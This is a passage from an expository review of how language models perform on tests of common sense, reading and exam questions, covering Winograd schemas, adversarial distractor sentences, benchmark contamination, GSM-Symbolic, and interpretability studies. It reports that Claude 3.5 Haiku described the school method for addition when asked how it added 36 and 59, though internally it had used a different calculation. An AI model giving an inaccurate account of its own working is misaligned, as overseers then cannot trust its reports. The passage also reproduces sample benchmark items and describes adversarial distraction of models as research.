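Levesque had already proposed a test made entirely of such pairs. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) named them after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his 1972 thesis. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Readers get both right without effort because they know that an object fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

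In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that counts how often "trophy" and "suitcase" appear near "big" in a large collection of text will probably choose the suitcase, because people often write about the size of suitcases. For the same reason it will probably choose the suitcase for "small" as well, and get one question right and one wrong. The same happens with any cue that the changed word does not affect, such as a preference for the noun nearest the pronoun. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program with only such cues should score about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

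A Winograd schema fails if the changed word is closely associated with one of the nouns. Levesque and colleagues rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also rejected a pair in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

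Good pairs were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour. He had to abandon many promising sentences. One said that Tom's books are full of mistakes and that some of "them" are "foolish" or "worthless". He abandoned it because people write "foolish mistake" far more often than "foolish book". The standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

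### From 58 to 90 per cent

In 2016 the speech-technology company Nuance offered $25,000 for a system that could match people on Winograd schemas. The contest opened with 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from published books, that lacked the schemas' paired wording. The best of the six entrants got 58 per cent right, and most of the others did no better than chance. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a page kept by the organisers, records that nobody won a prize or reached the second round, which was to use the schemas themselves. Nuance later withdrew the prize.

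Language models then improved very quickly. The table gives scores collected by Kocijan and colleagues on 273 sentences from the original collection and on WinoGrande, a larger, later set. A fine-tuned model is one that researchers have trained further on similar questions.

| Date | System | Original sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Language models written for the task | 63.7% | |
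| 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 70.7% | |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% | |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, fine-tuned on several common-sense tests | | 91.3% |
| | People | 92.1% (on 143 of the sentences) | 94% |

Models were close to human scores on the original sentences, so WinoGrande introduced a harder test. It collected about 44,000 questions from paid online workers, then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the set and removed the questions that the classifiers answered correctly too often. A question that such a crude method can answer probably contains a surface cue.

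The filter removed some cues but also damaged the design. It often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and by Kocijan and colleagues' count 56 per cent of the surviving questions had no partner. A model that relies on a cue shared by both sentences will get one of them wrong, but a sentence without its partner lacks this check. Some obvious associations also survived, as in a question that says a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and asks which of them had terrible nerves. Models came within three points of the human score in about two years.

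### Common sense or shortcuts

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the test, helped write the post-mortem. Its first author, Vid Kocijan, had, as a graduate student, built the system that scored 72.5 per cent. They concluded that a system can solve Winograd schemas without being able to reason with common sense, and that it had been a mistake to assume otherwise.

Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner must get "it" repaired or removed. A system can match "repaired" to the roof because the two words often appear together. But this flaw is too small to explain the scores of later systems. A system that solved all 37 by association and guessed the other 236 would get about 37 + 118 = 155 right, or 57 per cent.

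In a 2021 analysis, Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed models' high scores on Winograd schemas to lenient marking, cues left in the sentences, and knowledge the models had picked up from their huge training texts. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Marking is lenient if it gives credit for each sentence in a pair separately. If a system must get both right to earn a point, guessing earns 25 per cent on average, and a system that ignores the word that differs between them earns nothing.

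A more obvious leak is that training text contained the test itself, since people had been discussing the schemas online for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that one large training collection contained 58.2 per cent of the original sentences.

The third item on Elazar's list, that models use knowledge picked up elsewhere, is an odd complaint, because a person's common sense also consists partly of such knowledge. If a model learned from its texts how containers work and used that to pick the trophy, it did what the test was meant to require. GPT-3's score is the best evidence for this reading. Without special training for schemas, GPT-3 came close to the human score on sentences its designers had not written, though some of them may have appeared in its training text.

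The two explanations make different predictions about whether models can apply what they know to other tasks. Kocijan and colleagues pointed out that the facts about fitting are the same whether someone is reading about a trophy, loading a van or programming a robot, but they suspected that a fine-tuned model might apply those facts only when resolving pronouns. They also reported that models with the right answer often could not identify the right explanation for it, which is hard to reconcile with understanding why the trophy doesn't fit. Still, they thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that models which solved the existing schemas would also solve new ones on other subjects. These judgements concern models from 2022 and earlier.

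### The same sentences in other words

Gevers and colleagues tested for shortcuts by rewording all the usable questions in WinoGrande's validation set, the part on which researchers normally report results. Every model they tried did worse on the new version. LLaMA 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. On 100 reworded sentences from the original Winograd collection, it fell from 88 to 66 per cent, and some smaller models fell almost to 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

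Memorisation explains some of the larger drop, since those sentences were widely available online, but it explains little of the WinoGrande result. The training texts of one family of models contained only 22 of the validation questions, and those models did not do significantly better on them. Scores also fell on 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers its makers had never published.

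The results of another family of models, Pythia, are harder to explain as a gain in common sense. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the score on the questions in their original wording rose from 54 to 63 per cent, while the score on the reworded questions stayed at 52 or 53. If larger models had simply acquired more common sense, both scores should have risen.

However, the experiment changed the scoring method as well as the wording. The usual method puts each option into the blank and compares how probable the model finds the rest of the sentence. Gevers and colleagues moved the blank to the end, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. They regard this as a fairer measure, but it could penalise a model for a reason unrelated to understanding, because common words are more probable than rare ones in almost any sentence. Some reworded sentences may also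 be awkward, since all three judges accepted only 85 of a sample of 100. The experiment therefore shows that these models' scores depended heavily on presentation, but not how much those scores reflected common sense. It is even weaker evidence about current models, since the newest model tested was from 2024.

### One extra sentence

Reading tests went through the same cycle. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, has more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a phrase in the paragraph, which makes marking easy but means that a system never has to decide whether the paragraph contains an answer. It can look for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, near words that match the question, much as Watson's cruder scorers did.

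Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested whether systems were relying on similar wording in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). One of their paragraphs says that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added a final sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. This sentence is worded like the question but is irrelevant to it, and a system that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

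To make such sentences in bulk, a program changed the names, numbers and other key words of a question, generated a false answer of the same type as the right one, and combined the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the English. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75 to 36 per cent across 16 published systems. Human scores fell by about 13 points, partly because the researchers counted the worst result from several versions of each paragraph, so ordinary slips also lowered the score.

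This is strong evidence that the systems of 2017 matched words instead of working out what the paragraph said. Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences. It learned to ignore the added sentences, but failed again when Jia and Liang put them at the beginning and used different invented answers. Retraining KataGo similarly fixed the known attack but not its variants. Training on a wider range of examples may work better. *Power in Numbers* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write several misleading sentences for each paragraph, and recommends training with four of them to make a small model robust.

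Scores on the unaltered SQuAD test kept rising. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba gave exactly matching answers slightly more often than people, who did so about 82 per cent of the time. That figure understates how well people read, because people lost points for marking a slightly longer or shorter phrase than others had. A second version of SQuAD, released later that year, added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph cannot answer but that were written to look answerable. A system with an F1 score of 86 on the first version got 66 on the second. Within a year, systems had passed the human score on the second version too.

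### Distracting text and newer models

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested language models with a harder attack. Its questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and the added paragraphs form a false chain of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4 resisted the attack better than the other models tested, but with four false paragraphs its F1 score still fell from 91.1 to 77.0. That loss of 14 points out of 91 is much smaller than the loss of half in the other experiment, though the two used different questions.

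This weakness persisted in 2026. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that language models, including those that reason at length before answering, still do worse when irrelevant or misleading material surrounds a question. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 35.09 to 22.81 per cent when the researchers mixed in passages that contradicted the right answer. These percentages match 20 and 13 right answers out of 57, so the sample may have been small. A contradictory passage is also a different kind of obstacle from Jia and Liang's sentence. Careful readers can see that Jeff Dean is irrelevant, but someone who doesn't know the medicine has no sure way to tell which of two conflicting passages is right.

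Even fairly small models now score about as well as people on multiple-choice tests of common sense. People scored 89 per cent on CommonsenseQA when it came out in 2018. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that in October a model with 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the size of GPT-3, got 91 per cent right on 200 questions from the test.

Researchers have already moved on to harder questions, such as those in *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense that appeared in March. GPT-4o scored 39.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason first, scored 80.3, about twice the score of GPT-4o, which was released about two years earlier. Models averaged 95 per cent on puzzles about exponential growth, their best category, but only 40 per cent in two others. *BrainBench* suggests that the high score may be because classic examples, such as lily pads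 that double every day, are common in training text.

### Moving goalposts or proper method

Each of these tests went through the same stages. Researchers published questions that machines answered poorly, machines reached human scores within a few years, critics found that some of the success came from shortcuts, and someone wrote a new test. Defenders of the machines can fairly complain that the critics never accept a result.

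Levesque and colleagues left themselves open to this charge. Their strongest claim, in 2012, was that anything that answered a series of schemas correctly would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They did not defend that claim, and fell back on Turing's more modest position that such a system would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They preferred programs that reason from explicitly written knowledge, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better. Yet they also said that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world, would break the spirit of the test. When statistical systems passed, two of the three researchers decided that the test had been poor.

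Others had predicted this before any machine came close. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011, days before Watson's match aired, that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy said that spring that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with enough resources. Two years later Charles Ortiz suggested making systems explain their answers. Kocijan and colleagues now say they were all right. These critics cannot have changed the standard after machines met it, but their foresight does not prove that the winning models lacked common sense.

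The changes look most like proper method where the critic's suspicion led to an experiment that could have counted against it. If Jia and Liang's distracting sentence had left the 16 systems' scores unchanged, that would have been good evidence that the systems could read. Rewording the schemas was a similar test, though the change in marking makes its result less clear. Such experiments can also show differences of degree. Distraction lowered GPT-4's scores far less than those of the 2017 systems, and a critic who treated the two results alike would be ignoring the evidence.

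Critics who reject a success without saying what would count instead are more open to the charge of moving the goalposts. Kocijan and colleagues came close to doing this when they doubted that any set of many small questions of one kind could adequately test common sense. But they suggested other tests, such as having a machine read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They had avoided these at first because such tests are harder to mark than a choice between two answers, as in a Winograd schema. Language models are now routinely used for both tasks.

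## Language models on exam questions

Developers test language models on exams written for people, such as university entrance papers, medical exams and mathematics competitions, and often take a high mark to mean that the model understands the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examined what that inference assumes. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. It can still test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. A model may go wrong in ways that no student does, or earn marks by means that no student has, so researchers have tried to find out how models earn their marks.

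### How a model produces an answer

A language model on its own has no text to consult. It first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between tokens, so the numbers for "bat" can lose their connection with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. The weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed throughout and are not "a table of canned completions" (Lin, *Six misconceptions about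 large language models*, 2026).

Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Commercial chatbots often include a search engine or a calculator, but the studies below mostly tested models without them.

### Common facts and rare ones

Much of what a model gets right on a factual exam is recall, and recall depends on repetition. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed this in 2022 by counting, for each question in a trivia test, the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. A student who has read a fact in ten books can usually remember it.

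Accuracy at arithmetic also depended on repetition, at least in the models of that period. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that on some tasks accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the numbers most common in the training text than for the rarest. Someone who had learned the small table and the carrying rule in Levesque's Book B would do equally well with common and rare numbers.

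However, a model that reproduces a text accurately has not always learned it by rote. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker relies on memory much more, because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. Ghosh and colleagues therefore count a text as memorised only if the model predicts it better than it could have by learning from the rest of its training data. To measure this, they train a second copy of the model without that text. If L_out is the lowest error the second copy reaches on the text, and L_in is the error of the copy that trained on it, the score is (L_out − L_in) / L_out. An L_out of 0.5 and an L_in of 0.1 would give 0.8, and equal errors would give 0.

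They tested the new measure on open models and on artificial languages whose grammar they controlled. The usual measure counts a string as memorised once the model reproduces it well enough. By that measure, a model with 7 billion parameters memorised a common string after 6 rounds of training, a less common one after 10 and a rare one after 12. The new measure reversed the order. A common string shares most of its structure with other strings, so the model could have predicted it fairly well without seeing it.

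Trivia has much less structure of this kind. Nobody can work out a minor composer's birthplace from the birthplaces of other composers, so Kandpal's result probably does reflect memory.

It can also be hard to get a model to produce a memorized fact when the prompt approaches it from a new direction. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, invented 500 facts, wrote each in ten wordings and trained ten small open models on them. One was "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake." After five rounds of training, the models completed between 76 and 87 per cent of the descriptions exactly. The researchers then gave them 1,581 prompts that approached the facts differently. One described the director who had pitched a film to Helen and Blake, and stopped where the director's name belonged. The models supplied the right name 10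 to 24 per cent of the time. Also training them on some prompts of this form raised this to between 16 and 31 per cent.

Ma and colleagues concluded that the models memorise surface wording and fail to grasp who did what. Part of the failure comes from the training method. The models had to supply only what follows the first verb, so in that wording they never had to produce the name "Paxton". They also had to answer without the sentence in front of them, so this tests how they store facts rather than how they read.

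### Leaked questions

The cleanest way to measure contamination is to write a new exam as hard as the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

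The team hired people to write new problems without help from any language model, had others solve each one independently, and discarded those on which the answers differed, leaving 1,205. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two models trained only on text older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

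Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the old problems.

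Contamination had inflated these scores by a few points, but the models kept most of each score on new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 per cent and still solved more than half of the problems, which it could not have seen before. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training text, and inferred that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions.

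Tests with only a few famous versions are more vulnerable to memorization. Psychologists have long asked children where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind, which its training text probably included. On a newly written set, it scored about 10 points below people on every task, though still well above chance.

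### Answers without the question

In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave language models the answer options from multiple-choice exams without the questions. According to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the models did better in 11 of 12 cases than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, and the researchers found no evidence that memorisation explained their performance.

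Models trained specifically to exploit the options do far better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the options alone reached 87 per cent on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short scene. They reached 93 per cent on GoldenSwag, a variant that had looked more resistant to this trick, and 51 per cent on a set of picture questions with ten options each, without seeing the picture or the question. These figures show how far cues in the options reveal the answer, but they do not establish that an ordinary model uses those cues when it can read the question.

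A model can sometimes reason its way to the correct answer without seeing the question. In one example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is probably about recycling, since the other three do not degrade, and choose the can for that reason, as a clever student would.

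Reasoning models seem to use their extra working mainly on the question itself. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared 12 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, in 36 combinations of model and test. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of the 36 when the models saw both the questions and the options, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. Not all exams have options that give away the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found nothing to exploit in the four-option part of one law exam, and attributed this to how the exam's writers had worded the options.

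### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly from Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated 50 versions of each problem with the same solution steps. Most of the 25 models did worse on the rewritten problems. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, going from 95.0 to 94.9 per cent, while the score of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 87 to 79.1 per cent. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers concluded that language models do not reason logically but try to copy reasoning steps from their training text.

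Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with statistics that allow for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 did significantly worse on the rewritten problems. These problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the drop in 4 of the 8. The remaining failures had several causes. Phi-2 no longer did worse when it could write its solution as a short program for a computer to run, so it had more trouble with arithmetic than with working out what to do. Only two models seemed to depend purely on patterns from training. All the models were fairly small, and none was recent.

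The best-known part of the Apple study adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Clauses like this caused the largest drops in the study. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem first did not help most models. The table shows some of the results beside those from *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), which tested newer models on the same 100 school problems with irrelevant sentences added.

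| Model | Tested by | Without extra material | With irrelevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Golsefid | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Golsefid | 94.3% | 94.7% |
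| o4-mini | Golsefid | 98.0% | 96.6% |

Golsefid's figures in the last column give more weight to the problems she altered most, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-4o-mini's score fell a great deal in both, while the scores of two models from 2025 hardly fell.

### Were the clauses irrelevant?

One possible defence of the models on the kiwi problem is that people rarely mention a detail for no reason, and a number in a school problem is normally there to be used. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this defence on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its distracting clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged each clause and accepted only 117 as truly irrelevant.

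Some of the rejected clauses clearly change the problem. In one, officials review three of a basketball player's three-point baskets and count them as two-pointers, so a solver who ignores the clause gets the wrong total. On the unfiltered set, the replicators found drops about as large as Apple's, but on the 117 accepted problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

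The filter is also the weak point of the replication, because the language model used to pick out irrelevant clauses may have rejected some only because they confuse language models. Filtering with a second model, which kept about 36 per cent of the clauses, gave the same result, but that model could have the same bias. With only 117 problems, the replication could also miss a true loss of a few points.

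The defence does not cover all of the 2024 errors. In another of Apple's problems, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks that now cost $11 each and a ream of paper that now costs $19. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 per cent off everything and answered $261.90, although nothing in the wording suggests that Liam should pay last year's prices.

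The drop that Apple reported has mostly disappeared in strong models, and some of it came from badly written questions. This removes one argument against understanding, but it is weaker evidence for understanding, because the later models may have trained on many problems with distracting clauses after Apple's study made such problems well known.

Golsefid also found a failure that the newer models had not overcome. She altered the problems so that they had no answer, which a good response would point out. When she removed a necessary piece of information, the four models pointed out the flaw at least 92 per cent of the time. When the problem rested on something impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed it out only 7 or 8 per cent of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Her instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this, but the models still objected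 to missing information under the same instructions. A small open model pointed out the impossibility 47 per cent of the time, so greater capability did not help.

### Definitions without use

The Potemkin study looks for cases where a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it, a combination that would be strange in a person. The study's name comes from the sham villages of Russian legend, which had fronts and nothing behind them. In the leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a blank in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when the researchers asked, it agreed that the word did not rhyme.

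Mancoridis and colleagues define a potemkin as a misunderstanding of a concept that no person would have. They detect potemkins with a keystone, a small set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A model that answers the keystone correctly but misapplies the concept must have such a misunderstanding. In their main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct.

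The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had correctly defined. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When judging whether an example was genuine, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the raw error so that guessing counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with 23 per cent wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the group trained to reason at length, did best at judging examples and tied for worst at editing them.

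This is good evidence that an exam made of definitions would overstate what these models could do. The comparison with people is less secure, because it assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, and teachers often meet students who are exceptions. Some of the tasks are also hard for anybody. To judge examples of bias, the models read posts by Reddit users asking whether they were overreacting, and the researchers needed behavioural scientists to supply the right answers. The GPT-4o example does not have this weakness, since hardly anyone who can explain ABAB and hear that two words do not rhyme would use them as a rhyme. All seven models date from 2024 or the very beginning of 2025 and are well behind the current ones.

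### Which pages an answer depends on

If a model solves a problem by a general method, its answer should depend on training documents that demonstrate the method, whereas a recalled answer should depend on documents that state it. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much its answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. They applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the training text.

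The researchers found the answers to 55 per cent of factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 37 per cent for the larger. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to demonstrate a procedure, with a formula, a worked example or computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to slope problems with different numbers.

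The sample was a small part of the training text, so the answers to the mathematical questions may have appeared elsewhere. However, the answers to the factual questions did turn up in the same sample. The study therefore supports the view that the same model can answer one exam question by recalling a fact and the next by applying a method it picked up from many examples. Calling both kinds of answer "memorised" obscures this difference, although both abilities come from training on an enormous amount of text. The questions were elementary and the models were modest, so the result leaves open how well such methods work on harder questions or in stronger models.

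### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can also trace the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach the right answer, Austin, by association, since Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" often appear in the same texts, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

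The team built a simplified copy of the model out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. They then mapped which features increased the activity of others. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. The map also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used association as well as the two-step route.

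To check the map, the researchers suppressed the model's Texas features and substituted those for California. The model answered Sacramento. With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered Constantinople. Researchers used the same logic in the experiments on Leela when they swapped activity between chess positions. If the model had relied only on the link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin", replacing the state would not have produced another place's capital. The team acknowledged that the simplified copy only approximates the real model, and that it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

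The same project traced how a model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the total, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method that schools teach, adding the units and carrying the one. The method it actually used works for sums it has never seen, but it had apparently learned its explanation from people's writing. David Ferrucci wanted systems to give reasons that others can judge, but this model's explanation, though plausible, described a calculation it had not done.

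The step from storing answers to computing them is easier to see in a much smaller network. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 when the total reaches 113, as a clock does at 12. It was trained on about 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those right and failed on the rest, like a copy of Levesque's Book A with most of the pages missing. Long afterwards, its score on the other sums rose to almost 100 per cent, an effect researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had come to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which works for every pair.

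### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, base an account of understanding on findings like these. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. At the conceptual level, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the level of the state of the world, it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the level of principles, it replaces separate facts with a rule that covers them.

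Their main example of the conceptual level is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge under any description, in several languages, and when the input included a picture of the bridge. It was most active only when that bridge was present, so it was not a feature for bridges in general. When the researchers raised its activity to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

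For Beckmann and Queloz, a feature that represents the bridge must not only vary with it but also help produce the model's behaviour, and forcing the feature to be active showed that it does. This is their answer to a sceptic who objects that any good predictor will contain something that varies with the bridge without being about it. If understanding means an internal grasp of structure, this is a strong case for the conceptual level. It has no bearing on understanding in Searle's sense, which their definition is not meant to cover.

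There is less evidence for the higher levels of understanding. The Texas features show a model using a fact about the world, but Ma and colleagues' models stored facts that they could not retrieve when asked from another direction. The clearest case of a model learning a principle is a tiny network that only did addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a rule for the last digit. Beckmann and Queloz accept such mixtures, and think it is more useful to ask which mechanism performs a given task than how to classify language models as a whole. Their view fits the evidence better than a single verdict would, but it is hard to refute because they can attribute almost any failure to a cruder mechanism.

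### Only statistics

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take the opposite view, that language models draw words from a learned probability distribution and only appear to reason, because their training text is full of people's reasoning. On their account, a model asked who first walked on the Moon produces "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation, and a model trained only on astrology would produce plausible astrology.

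The Armstrong question is the easiest example for Floridi and colleagues, since repetition probably does explain that answer. The Dallas question is harder for them. They write that data correlations alone drive the process, with no reference to a model of the world, yet the answer changed to Sacramento when researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California ones. They could reply that those features come from correlations in text. That is true, but if correlations can build an internal map from cities to states to capitals, then relying only on correlations doesn't rule out a grasp of structure. As for the astrology example, a person who had read only astrology would also give astrological answers.

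Floridi and colleagues argue more convincingly that models generate explanations without testing them against reality. The sums that o4-mini completed from impossible premises are an example, as is Haiku's account of its own addition. A search engine or a calculator can provide some of the missing checks, but they respond that the need for such tools proves their point.

Lin recommends describing which tasks a system can reliably do rather than attributing beliefs to it, which avoids the choice between calling it a parrot and calling it a mind. Lin also separates what the weights store from what the current text contains and what the system fetches from outside. Ma and colleagues tested knowledge stored in the weights, and Apple's kiwi problems tested the use of information in the current text.

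### Causal concepts

Melanie Mitchell, who had doubted in 2011 that scaling up Watson would produce humanlike intelligence, returned to the subject in 2023 with the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer. They cited a survey in which 480 language researchers split 51 to 49 per cent over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer called concepts "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". They defined a concept as an internal model that includes causes, which lets someone work out what would happen if something were different. They doubted that language models had such concepts, but allowed that very large statistical models might have a form of understanding unlike ours.

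Their demand is useful because a tester can change a cause and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The psychologist Tomer Ullman did this in 2023 with a story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A reader who considers only the label will say that the person expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the person were deceived. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that one can see through a transparent bag. The model could represent what someone believed, but it did not infer on its own that a transparent bag makes the popcorn visible.

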